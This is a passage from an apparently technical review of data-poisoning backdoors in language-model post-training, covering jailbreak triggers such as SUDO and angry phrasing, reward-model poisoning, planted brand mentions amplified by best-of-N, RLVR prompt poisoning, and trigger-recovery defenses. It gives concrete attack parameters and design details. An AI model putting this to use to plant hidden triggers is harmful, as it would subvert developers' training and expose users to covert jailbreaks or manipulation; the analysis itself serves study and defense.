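The attack limited to murder suggests that the strength of the reversal matters. At 3 percent, its reward model had an accuracy of 30.2 under the trigger, close to the random attack's at 4 or 5 percent. But concentrating the triggered prompts on one topic also makes them a much larger share of that topic's prompts, so this result is ambiguous too.

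A direct test would vary one cause at a time. For example, a researcher could run PPO with the reward model poisoned at 5 percent on a pool in which only 1 percent of prompts contain SUDO, then use the reward model poisoned at 1 percent on a pool in which 5 percent do. The 13B reward model could also have helped separate the causes, because it was already as reversed at a poisoning rate of 3 percent as the 7B model was at 5 percent. A policy trained with it on the 3 percent pool would have had a strong reversal and few triggered prompts, but all the policies were trained with 7B reward models.

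### What a separate prompt pool would do

Rando and Tramèr list their assumption of a shared pool as a limitation of their study. If the developer runs PPO on fresh prompts without SUDO, ρ in the formula above is zero, and typing SUDO after deployment should have no more effect than on an unpoisoned policy.

This prediction assumes that the poisoned conversations don't reach the policy in some other way. If they are also in the supervised fine-tuning data, the policy may learn to comply after SUDO before reinforcement learning starts. PPO on clean prompts might then fail to remove that behavior, because the trigger never appears in them. An attacker could also get the trigger into a new prompt pool if the developer collects prompts from the public. Rando and Tramèr raise the possibility that developers will automatically reuse feedback from chat products with millions of untrusted users.

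Published tests of prompt-side triggers with a separate pool are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from Baumgärtner and colleagues, who found that separating the data for the two models weakened their attack, but that attack rewarded mentions of an entity in the response. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models, so anyone with the computing power could test this by running PPO on clean prompts and then trying the trigger.

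The outcome is harder to predict when the prompt pool is only partly shared. Suppose a developer adds 127,500 fresh prompts to Rando and Tramèr's 42,500. About 2,100 prompts still contain SUDO, but their share falls from 5 percent to 1.25 percent. This dilution changes little if the attack depends on the number of useful rollouts, but the attack could fail if it depends on the balance between rewarded compliance and rewarded refusals. The outcome probably depends on what the fresh prompts contain, since thousands of harmful requests would add much more pressure to refuse than requests for recipes or maths.

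### Angry phrasing as a trigger

A trigger made from ordinary language, such as the word "How" in Wang and colleagues' attack, can appear in new prompts without the attacker inserting it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for a trigger that was common enough to occur naturally but tied to a particular kind of user, and they used an angry tone in a violent request.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences that varied in topic, style and intensity. They used representative sentences from this collection in the poisoned comparisons and kept 560 others for testing. The intended trigger is anger itself, so the attack succeeds only if angry sentences that were not in the training data also work. For comparison, the researchers poisoned the same kind of violent requests using SUDO as the trigger.

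Most of their experiments used direct preference optimization, but two models were trained with a reward model and PPO. The table gives the share of violent requests to which these two models gave a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Model and poisoning rate | Trained on SUDO, tested with SUDO | Trained on SUDO, tested with new angry sentences | Trained on anger, tested with the training sentences | Trained on anger, tested with new angry sentences |
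|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 62.5% | 42.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 70.1% | 46.3% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 62.3% | 43.7% | 63.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 70.3% | 49.4% | 74.5% | 75.4% |

The models trained on anger responded to new sentences about as often as to familiar ones, so they had learned something more general than a list of phrases. It is less clear how much the poisoning contributed, because models trained on SUDO, which had never had anger as a trigger, also gave harmful responses to 42 to 49 percent of violent requests with an angry sentence attached. These small models may have often complied with such requests anyway, or poisoning violent requests with SUDO may have made them more compliant with violence in general. Training on anger raised the rate by 15 to 26 percentage points over those models, which is a substantial effect but much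 smaller than a success rate of 75 percent suggests.

The 1 percent attack with SUDO is not directly comparable with Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5 percent, though it seems to contradict it. Dutta and colleagues concentrated the poison on violent requests and tested on the same kind of request, much like the attack on the topic of murder that worked at 3 percent. They counted harmful responses, while Rando and Tramèr averaged rewards. Dutta and colleagues' models were also weak to start with, giving harmful responses to 22 to 25 percent of inputs outside the target group.

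An independently gathered pool of harmful prompts would probably include some angry, violent ones, so using a separate pool might not protect against this trigger. Dutta and colleagues modeled their pipeline on Rando and Tramèr's and did not set out to test this. It is unknown how many such prompts the pool would need for the trigger to reach the policy.

### The starting policy must sometimes comply

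Triggered prompts are useless to the attacker if the policy refuses all of them, since p in the formula is then zero. For Rando and Tramèr's starting policies, p was probably well above zero. These policies had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and their responses were clearly more harmful than they were after clean PPO. The fine-tuning data also included the poisoned conversations, which would have made compliance after SUDO more common from the start.

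Better evidence comes from an attack that doesn't involve a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. The attacker has no preference data to poison and can't alter the program, but *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that adding prompts can be enough. Each poisoned prompt combines a checkable problem with a harmful request and sets rules under which refusing the request also leaves the problem unanswered. A refusal therefore gets no reward, while a response that complies and solves the problem gets the full reward. The program still works as intended, but the attacker uses the prompt to control what it rewards.

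The researchers added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 maths problems, 10,000 coding problems or 13,000 science questions. The poisoning rate was therefore 1.5 to 2.4 percent, though they report it as under 2 percent in one place and about 2 percent in another. They then trained five models with GRPO. Before training, the trigger produced at least one harmful response in eight attempts for 9 to 25 percent of test requests, depending on the model. After training, that rose to 61 to 76 percent. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within a point of those of models trained on clean data.

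Counting the backdoor as successful if any of eight attempts succeeds makes it look more reliable than it is for a user who asks once. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the five models, the average harmfulness score over many samples rose from 0.05 to 0.35. That is a large increase, but the typical response was still not harmful.

The attack's success depended on how the researchers chose the poisoned prompts. They kept only those to which similar open models had sometimes given a response that both complied and passed the check. With this filter, the trained model gave harmful responses to 59 percent of the triggered requests in JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Without it, the rate was 9.3 percent, lower than the 18 percent that the same trigger achieved before any training. On two other test sets, the attack without the filter did only slightly better than the trigger on the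 untrained model. The rewards were the same in both cases, but with the filter, a model was more likely to sample a response that could earn them.

The study also bears on the question Rando and Tramèr left open, because it used no reward model whose reversal could become stronger with more poison. The result depended much more on the number of poisoned prompts than on their share of the training data. A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained only on the 200 poisoned prompts reached 66.5 percent, and one trained on the same prompts mixed with 8,000 maths problems reached 67.1. But refusals earned no reward on the maths problems. They did on nearly every clean prompt in Rando and Tramèr's pool, so the poisoned share could matter much more there.

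The low poisoning rate also understates how often the policy encountered the trigger during training. In the attack on verifiable rewards, GRPO drew eight rollouts for each prompt in each of five passes, so the 200 poisoned prompts produced 8,000 triggered rollouts. Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent attack used far more poisoned prompts but produced only about 2,100 triggered rollouts, if PPO drew one per prompt. On that assumption, the attack on verifiable rewards gave the policy about four times as many opportunities to find and repeat the rewarded behavior.

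*Backdoors in RLVR* also reports rerunning Rando and Tramèr's attack with a different trigger word and a poisoning rate of 5 percent. This attack produced the weakest backdoor of the methods compared. The researchers attribute this to a weak reward signal. Another possible reason is that their models were already tuned as chat assistants and would have complied less often at the start than Rando and Tramèr's did. If so, a reward model's backdoor is harder to pass on to a policy that is already good at refusing.

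The attack on verifiable rewards uses a long block of instructions as its trigger, which the researchers acknowledge is easier to detect than a single word. Attacks on a reward model can use a short trigger because the poisoned comparisons give it a meaning. With verifiable rewards, the trigger itself has to make refusal unrewarding, which takes more text.

### What a defender sees

Ordinary evaluation shows very little sign of the backdoor. The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean pairs as the unpoisoned ones, and the policies' average harmlessness on clean prompts held up. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the overall training curves for reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's responses are) also showed no clear sign of it.

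A stable average can hide damage. In the sample responses that Rando and Tramèr published, policies from the 10 percent attack replied to harmful requests that lacked SUDO with only an ellipsis. Such replies score well on harmlessness, but anyone who read them or measured their quality would notice the problem. They aren't specific evidence of a backdoor, since even the unpoisoned policies gave odd replies such as "Sorry, what?"

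The training data can reveal more. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, SUDO appears at the end of about 2,100 prompts, so counting unusual words would find it. Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks. The angry sentences in Dutta and colleagues' attack are much less conspicuous. Each appears only two to four times, and they raise perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) by 2.7 percent, compared with 59 percent for SUDO. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to find the poisoned examples, it did better the more they told it about the trigger, but a real defender wouldn't have that information.

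Six existing defenses were tested on a 1-billion-parameter model poisoned with angry sentences through direct preference optimization. Without a defense, new angry sentences triggered the backdoor 75.8 percent of the time. Five of the defenses left the rate above 70 percent. The strongest, which merges the suspect model with others, reduced it to 53.2 percent.

If the data are gone or too large to inspect, a defender can try to recover the trigger from the finished policy. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this. The organizers trained five LLaMA-2 7B policies, each with a different secret trigger, and asked teams to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the responses as harmful as possible. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 3 × 10²² five-token suffixes alone. Teams could measure harm with a clean reward model.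 The organizers later hinted that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The average rewards of the five policies summed to 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team's suffixes lowered the sum to −33.4, about 91 percent of the drop caused by the planted triggers, and the runner-up's suffixes achieved 84 percent. The runner-up found one trigger exactly, ILoveAppleJuice, and another except for its final exclamation mark.

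Both teams relied on comparing the five policies. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that occur often in the poisoned prompts. All five policies started from the same base model, so the tokens whose embeddings in one policy differed most from those in the others were likely parts of that policy's trigger. This reduced the search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the policies. A defender with a single suspect model would not normally have four related models to compare it with. The third-placed team didn't use this comparison and got 65 percent of the way.

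The policies were also unusually easy targets, since Rando and colleagues poisoned 25 percent of the data to make the backdoors strong. A policy poisoned at 5 percent would probably show weaker signs of a backdoor. A successful search also doesn't necessarily find the attacker's trigger. For the policy whose trigger was ILoveAppleJuice, the winning team found a suffix that shared no tokens with the trigger and drew even more harmful responses. Such a suffix shows that the policy is unsafe, but blocking it would leave the attacker's trigger working.

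Shen and colleagues tried to make the poisoned model output its trigger. Asking it directly failed completely, as did training on reversed examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt. Even with 200 guesses, the best match was almost useless. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the guesses. The model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to ten harmful requests, and the reward depended on how often the poisoned model complied, with a bonus for short triggers. Almost all the early guesses received no reward, so the researchers saved the rare good ones and reused them in later training steps.

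After this training, the model with the jailbreak backdoor proposed SUDO as its trigger. Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger averaged between 0.54 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Knowing the trigger made the backdoor much easier to remove. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the jailbreak model to refuse requests that contained the recovered triggers, and its compliance when SUDO was present fell from 79 percent to 5 percent. A filter that checked incoming prompts for recovered triggers was right about 96 percent of the time on average.

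This method needs no sibling models, but the defender must know what kind of misbehavior to look for, because the reward depends on detecting it. The backdoors also came from supervised fine-tuning, and the reversed examples used to prepare the model included the poisoned examples. When a backdoor comes from a reward model and the fine-tuning data are clean, no dataset pairs the trigger with harmful answers. The closest substitute is the rollouts from policy optimization, if the developer kept them.

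## How a response-side trigger reaches the policy

The policy has to write a response-side trigger before the reward model can reward it. Reward models also learn this kind of backdoor from a small share of poisoned comparisons, so the attack is more likely to fail during policy optimization than during reward model training.

### A fixed phrase in the response

An appendix to *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* covers only the reward model. The researchers used four preference datasets of Stack Exchange answers, translations, summaries and paraphrases. They altered 1 percent of the data and trained reward models based on GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) and LLaMA-7B. They tested two triggers, "GOOD!" and "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!", and placed each before the response's own text.

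For the test, the trigger was added to responses that people had rejected. The reward models then scored the rejected response higher in 82.0 to 91.0 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset, model and trigger. A LLaMA-7B reward model trained on clean data does so in about 25 percent of ordinary pairs. The trigger sentence worked slightly better than the trigger word, and LLaMA-7B was barely more resistant than the smaller GPT-2. On pairs without a trigger, average accuracy fell by about 2 points for GPT-2 and by less than 1 point for LLaMA-7B.

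The researchers doubt that the attack is practical, because most institutions select and protect their data carefully. That may be true of large companies, but the argument is less convincing when applied to developers who download public datasets.

The study did not train a policy with the backdoored reward models. It trained policies only with clean reward models, to test whether a more consistent reward model leads to more useful answers. The high success rates are therefore not evidence that the backdoor would transfer to a policy. Transfer might well depend on the trigger, since a chat model may sometimes open an answer by calling the question a good one, but a translation model has no reason to.

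### Praise and criticism of six names

Baumgärtner and colleagues traced a response-side trigger through to the policy. Their trigger is a mention of a named entity with a chosen sentiment, either favorable or hostile. The six entities were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. They tested each entity with both sentiments on two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

| | HH-RLHF | SHP |
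|---|---|---|
| Source | Conversations with an AI assistant | Questions and answers on Reddit |
| Clean comparisons | 43,835 | 348,718 |
| Poisoned comparisons added | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1.0%) |
| Poisoned replies added to supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 (2.3%) | 2,000 (5.1%) |

To produce a poisoned reply, the researchers gave Google's language model PaLM 2 a reply that people had preferred and asked it to write a similar one as someone with the chosen opinion of the entity. Some results are clumsy, such as a reply on preventing wrinkles that ends with the remark that Coca-Cola has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years. But the poisoned replies stay close to the originals in wording and meaning, so a filter that looks for unusual text would probably miss them.

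At least half of the poisoned comparisons ranked a reply that mentioned the entity with the desired sentiment above the reply people had rejected. The others taught the reward model which sentiment to prefer. Some ranked a mention with the desired sentiment above one with the opposite sentiment, and the rest ranked the originally rejected reply, which didn't mention the entity, above a mention with the opposite sentiment. When the researchers left out the pairs about sentiment, the reward model rewarded almost any mention. About 98 to 99 percent of the time, it preferred a mention with the opposite sentiment to the reply people had originally preferred.

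The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters). The table shows how often it scored a poisoned reply higher than the reply people had preferred. This is a demanding test because the poisoned training data contained no such comparisons.

| Sentiment of the mention | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 30.5% | 95.2% | 62.1% | 91.2% |
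| Hostile | 13.9% | 80.4% | 67.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

The average accuracy of the poisoned and clean reward models on clean pairs differed by at most 0.1 points, so ordinary validation would not reveal the attack.

The poisoned models look about equally biased on the two datasets, but poisoning raised the preference for the version with the mention by about 66 points on HH-RLHF and only 25 on SHP. On SHP, the clean reward model already chose that version about two thirds of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more smoothly than the average Reddit user. If so, part of the poisoned model's 89.8 percent reflects style and not the entity.

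The reward model's preference also extended to similar entities. When the researchers replaced each entity with a similar one, such as Coca-Cola with Pepsi or refugees with migrants, the preference fell from 87.8 to 63.8 percent on HH-RLHF and from 89.8 to 75.4 percent on SHP. An attacker trying to promote one soft drink might therefore also promote its competitor, though less strongly.

### Three rounds of best-of-N

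The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the preferred replies, including the poisoned ones, so it sometimes mentioned the entity even before the reward model was used. It then went through three rounds of best-of-N, with 32 replies per prompt.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of desired mentions tended to rise over the rounds and reached at least 10 percent after the third. By this standard, 18 of the 24 succeeded. The table shows seven attacks, chosen to cover the range of outcomes. The second column is the reward model's preference for poisoned replies over the originally preferred ones, measured as in the table above.

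| Attack | Reward model's preference | After supervised fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, favorable, SHP | 88.0% | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Refugees, favorable, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Shell, hostile, HH-RLHF | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Coca-Cola, hostile, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Coca-Cola, favorable, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
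| Shell, hostile, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Refugees, hostile, HH-RLHF | 72.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

In 10 of the 12 favorable attacks, the final policy mentioned the entity in at least 95 percent of its replies, even when the entity was irrelevant to the prompt. Users would soon notice an assistant that brings up Shell in nearly every answer, so these attacks are too obvious to be useful. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker might prefer the policy to mention the entity only on certain prompts, which would make the attack a mixed one.

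### Why hostile mentions were harder

Eleven of the 12 favorable attacks succeeded, compared with seven of the 12 hostile ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that hostile opinions are generally harder to plant, but they don't explain why.

The reward model probably contributed to the hostile attacks' weaker results on HH-RLHF. The dataset's conversations come from people who were choosing the more helpful reply, and a sudden attack on a company is rarely helpful. The clean reward model preferred the hostile version only 13.9 percent of the time, so poisoning had to change its preferences more, and the poisoned model still preferred hostile mentions less strongly than favorable ones. This explanation doesn't work for SHP, where the favorable attacks also did better even though the clean reward model preferred hostile mentions slightly more than favorable ones.

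After supervised fine-tuning and before best-of-N selection, the policies made the desired mention in an average of 9.6 percent of replies for favorable attacks on HH-RLHF and 1.3 percent for hostile ones. On SHP, the averages were 19 and 6 percent. The researchers had added the same number of poisoned replies for each sentiment, but the policies imitated the hostile ones less often. Best-of-N therefore had fewer hostile mentions to select from.

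PaLM 2 also classified the sentiment of the mentions, but less reliably. In a manual check, its labels were right for 93 percent of the policy's replies in the favorable attacks on HH-RLHF and 80 percent in the hostile ones. These errors make the low rates somewhat uncertain but can't explain the failures, because in most failed attacks the policy hardly mentioned the entity at all.

### How selection multiplies a rare pattern

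Suppose that each sampled reply contains the pattern with probability p, the base rate. All N replies lack it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that a batch contains at least one example is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table gives this chance for a batch of 32 and the corresponding number of batches in one round on SHP's 39,000 prompts.

| Base rate p | Chance of at least one example in 32 | Prompts out of 39,000 |
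|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 82% | 32,200 |
| 0.8% | 23% | 8,800 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 1,230 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 125 |

When p is small, P is close to N times p, so one round of best-of-32 can make a rare pattern at most about 32 times as common in the next training set. It reaches that limit only if the reward model ranks a response with the pattern first whenever one appears. If p is zero, P is zero for any N.

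The effect of selection compounds over rounds. If selection from batches of 32 were perfect and the policy reproduced its training set exactly, a pattern with a base rate of 0.1 percent would reach 3 percent after one round, 64 percent after two and nearly 100 percent after three. Three such rounds would be equivalent to one round with batches of 32³, or 32,768.

Growth in the experiments was far slower than this. The fastest in any round was about sevenfold, for favorable mentions of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF. Hostile mentions of the same company rose from 0.8 percent to 1.1 percent in the first round, whereas perfect selection would have raised them to 23 percent.

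One reason is that a reply with the mention has to rank first out of 32, which is harder than winning a single comparison. If it beats each rival 92 percent of the time and the 31 comparisons are independent, it beats them all only about 8 percent of the time. The true chance is higher because real comparisons aren't independent. A well-written mention will beat most of its rivals, while a clumsy one will lose to many. Even so, a reward model can strongly prefer the mention in pairwise comparisons and still often pick a reply without it.

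The test pairs may also overstate how strongly the reward model favors the policy's own mentions. They used mentions written by PaLM 2, while best-of-N scores mentions written by FLAN-T5. If part of the reward model's preference on SHP was for PaLM 2's style, the policy's mentions would have received a smaller bonus. This could explain why favorable mentions of Coca-Cola on SHP reached only 6.1 percent, while favorable mentions of refugees on HH-RLHF reached 99.7 percent from nearly the same starting rate and with a similar reward-model score.

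### Does an attack need a base rate of 5.3 percent?

An attacker who can poison only the reward model has to rely on the mentions that a clean policy makes on its own. Baumgärtner and colleagues observed that every attack succeeded if the policy made the desired mention more than 5.3 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning. They infer that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only if the clean policy mentioned the entity at least that often, as it might for very common entities.

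All 12 attacks with a starting rate above 5.3 percent succeeded, which suggests that such a rate was sufficient in these experiments. It wasn't necessary, because six of the 12 attacks that started at or below 5.3 percent also succeeded. The lowest starting rate of a successful attack was 0.8 percent.

The threshold comes from a single case, the hostile attack on Shell in SHP, which had the highest starting rate of any failed attack. The HH-RLHF results alone would have suggested a much lower threshold, because all ten attacks that began at 0.8 percent or more succeeded and the two failures began at 0.3 and 0.6 percent. On SHP, no threshold separates the outcomes, since an attack that began at 3.0 percent succeeded while others failed from 3.2, 3.8 and 5.3 percent. For the starting rate, the full results in the appendix contradict the caption of the paper's chart of success against poisoning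 strength, which describes a lower bound below which all attacks failed.

The paper has a similar threshold for the reward model, which supposedly has to prefer poisoned replies to the originally preferred ones at least 82.8 percent of the time. This threshold is closer to a necessary condition, since three of the four attacks below it failed. The exception, which the researchers point out, was the hostile attack on Coca-Cola in HH-RLHF, where the reward model preferred the poisoned replies 71.4 percent of the time. But three of the 20 attacks that reached the threshold also failed, including one at 94.0 percent.

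Success was correlated with both the starting rate and the reward model's preference, and the correlation with the reward model's preference became stronger in later rounds. The two causes are hard to separate because both models were trained on the same poisoned replies, so when one model learned an entity and sentiment poorly, the other often did too. For example, both measures were low in the hostile attacks on Pfizer and refugees in HH-RLHF, and either could have caused the failure.

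The paper is also unclear about what the starting rate measures. It describes the same series of results in one place as the share of samples with the desired mention, and in another as the share of prompts whose top-ranked reply has one. If 5.3 percent is the share of prompts whose top-ranked reply out of 32 has the mention, the rate per sample could be as low as 0.17 percent, assuming that the reward model always ranked replies with the mention above those without. That would make the apparent requirement about 30 times weaker.

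Baumgärtner and colleagues never ran an attack on the reward model alone. All 24 policies were trained on poisoned replies in supervised fine-tuning, so their starting rates are not those of a clean policy. A clean policy would presumably almost never praise Shell in an answer about bed bugs, so an attack that relied on the reward model alone could fail. The base rate such an attack would need is unknown, and it would vary with the batch size, the number of rounds and the strength of the reward model's preference.

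A direct experiment would fine-tune the policy on clean replies, leave the poisoned reward models unchanged, and measure the base rate per sample. The common names would probably start at different rates, giving a natural range. Adding small, known numbers of poisoned replies to supervised fine-tuning would then show how much the base rate matters when the reward model stays the same.

### Best-of-N compared with PPO and GRPO

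These results may not carry over to other algorithms. Best-of-N exploits rare successes unusually well because it trains the policy only on the winning replies and has no KL penalty.

GRPO learns from every rollout in a group. Suppose one of 32 rollouts contains the pattern and scores 1, while the others all score 0. The successful rollout gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, and each of the others gets about −0.18. This strongly reinforces the pattern, but only through one rollout in 32, and limits on each update restrict how much the policy can change. In a real group, the other rollouts also differ in quality, and those differences can outweigh a small bonus for the pattern.

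Shen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they used GRPO to make a poisoned model guess its own trigger. Even when the model sampled a promising guess early on, the update was too weak to make it or similar guesses more common. They saved guesses whose reward was above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, and replaced 10 percent of the newly sampled guesses with saved ones. The experiment shows that sampling a rewarded pattern once or twice may not be enough to make it more common, but not that a response-side backdoor would fail under GRPO, because the reward came from testing whether a guess worked rather than from a backdoored reward model. Best-of-N has part of the same effect as reusing saved guesses, because every winner goes into the next training set.

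PPO can reinforce an uncommon pattern under some conditions. The RankPoison policy that learned to use exclamation marks in most of its responses was trained with PPO. If it started out using them about as rarely as the clean policy, in under 2 percent of responses, this is another case where the starting rate was well below 5.3 percent. But an exclamation mark is a single token that can end almost any sentence, while a favorable remark about Pfizer takes several words that have to fit together and would fit in few places in an ordinary answer.

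### Separate data for the two models

As defenses, Baumgärtner and colleagues propose taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using different data sources for the reward model and supervised fine-tuning. They had a clean reward model rank replies from the poisoned policies at each stage, then counted the mentions among the top-ranked replies. This evidence is indirect because they did not train a policy on the clean model's choices.

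After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean reward model picked few replies that mentioned the entity, even where the poisoned model picked many from the same batches. This suggests that the attack would stall early if only the policy's data were poisoned. But the clean model chose such replies once most of the policy's replies mentioned the entity. A neutral reward model can only filter out a pattern if some replies lack it, so the defense would be weaker against an attacker who had heavily poisoned supervised fine-tuning.

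*Best-of-Venom* does not test the opposite case, in which the reward model is poisoned and the policy is clean. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both cases separately with PPO, but with a prompt-side trigger. They added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to harmful requests. Their policies were Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary examples and 4,500 examples of refusals. For the preference stage, they used the harmlessness part of the HH-RLHF dataset.

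| Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model and PPO prompts | Harmful compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusal examples poisoned | No PPO yet | Over 90% |
| 2% of refusal examples poisoned | Clean | Near zero |
| Clean | Up to 5% poisoned | Near zero |
| 2% of refusal examples poisoned | 5% poisoned | High for the larger models, but not for Qwen3 1.7B |

Poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples takes only 90 examples. Sanderson and colleagues describe clean PPO as deactivating the backdoor and a poisoned reward model as bringing it out. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the 90 examples make compliance common whenever the trigger is present, and PPO then strengthens or removes that behavior depending on the reward. After clean fine-tuning on thousands of refusal examples, the policy rarely complies, so the poisoned reward model has very little compliance to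 reward.

The poisoned reward model failed on its own, which also qualifies Rando and Tramèr's earlier result. Their attack worked at 5 percent, but mainly with poisoned fine-tuning data and on policies that had probably received less refusal training, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

A response-side trigger might be more effective than this comparison suggests. An unconditional bonus for mentioning Shell applies to every prompt, so no clean prompts in the training pool counteract it. If a clean policy mentioned Shell as often as it complied with triggered requests, the mentions would probably spread more easily than compliance.

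Separate data sources help only if the same attacker can't reach both. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two uncoordinated attackers with different triggers. One poisoned 1 percent of the refusal examples, and the other poisoned 3 percent of the comparisons. After PPO on Llama-3 8B, the first trigger had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. When both stages used the same trigger, poisoning both could succeed even when poisoning either one alone failed. Storing the two kinds of data as separate datasets gives a developer little protection if both come from the same forum or public collection.

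Even complete separation protects mainly against patterns that a clean policy rarely writes. It would do little against a bonus for longer answers. If the bonus is instead for favorable mentions of a particular company, clean fine-tuning data could leave the attack without the examples it needs, unless the policy picks up the habit elsewhere in its training.

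## Why a pattern that is never sampled is not reinforced

Suppose an attacker has planted a large bonus for a phrase that a clean policy never writes. A short argument says that the bonus will have no effect on training:

1. Each update to the policy uses only rollouts that the reward model has scored.
2. A response that the policy has not sampled gets no score.
3. The reward planted on such a response therefore contributes nothing to the update.

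The first premise comes from the policy-gradient formula, on which PPO and GRPO are both based. For a single prompt x, the average reward J is the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all possible responses y. Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that increases J fastest, the gradient, written ∇J. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

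The sum covers every possible response, so the planted reward does appear in it. But no computer can add up 10⁹⁴⁰ terms. Training instead draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the policy and uses the estimate

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ r(x, yᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

The estimate depends on the reward function only through its values at the n sampled responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that if every reward is 0 or 1, the estimate is exactly zero unless the batch contains a response with reward 1.

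PPO and GRPO replace the reward with an advantage and limit the size of each update, but neither change lets unsampled responses contribute to the update. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) derives GRPO's gradient and shows that the advantage and the limits set the size of a step, while its direction comes from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. The baselines that both algorithms subtract from each reward also come from sampled rollouts. According to *ShiQ* (2025), each policy-gradient update requires new completions, so these methods take a lot of compute.

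If two training runs use the same random seed and their reward models differ only in the bonus for the phrase, the first batch contains the same rollouts in both runs. If none of those rollouts contains the phrase, the scores and the update are also the same, and so is the second batch. The runs can diverge only after a rollout contains the phrase, so the chance that the bonus changes anything is no greater than the chance that at least one rollout contains it.

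Even computing the full sum would not help the attacker much, because the formula weights each response by its probability. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that changing the rewards of sufficiently improbable responses barely alters the policy, even with exact gradients. Their proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, and longer training requires a smaller initial probability for the guarantee to hold. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) reaches a related result, that the expected gradient vanishes when rewards vary little under the policy. The standard deviation of a 3-point bonus on a one-in-a-billion response is only about 0.0001.

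The first premise has exceptions in practice. For example, Rando and Tramèr added a term to PPO that trains the policy to imitate ordinary text from a dataset. Such a term can make a phrase more likely even if no rollout contains it, but this effect does not come from the reward model.

### Three meanings of "never"

Saying that a policy "never" writes a pattern can mean that the pattern has a probability of exactly zero, that it is unlikely to be sampled even once during the training run, or that it didn't appear in a test.

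A response rarely has a probability of exactly zero, because the output layer of a language model normally gives every token a positive probability, and so every finite response has one too (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). True zeros usually come from truncated sampling. Top-k sampling considers only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling considers only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends truncation during reinforcement learning because it keeps very unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. DeepSeek applies the same restriction to the policy when computing the update.

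Truncation can rule out patterns that are only moderately rare. Suppose the first token of a phrase has a 1 percent probability, and more likely tokens account for 96 percent. Top-p sampling at 0.95 will never select it, although ordinary sampling would select it about once in a hundred tries. But the exclusion may not last, because the set of permitted tokens changes with the policy and the context.

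More often, the probability is positive but too small for the pattern to be likely to appear during the run. A run of 100,000 rollouts will probably include a pattern with a probability of one in 10,000 and almost certainly miss one with a probability of one in a billion. Training without a backdoor has the same problem. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds that the rarity of correct rollouts limits progress on very hard questions under GRPO.

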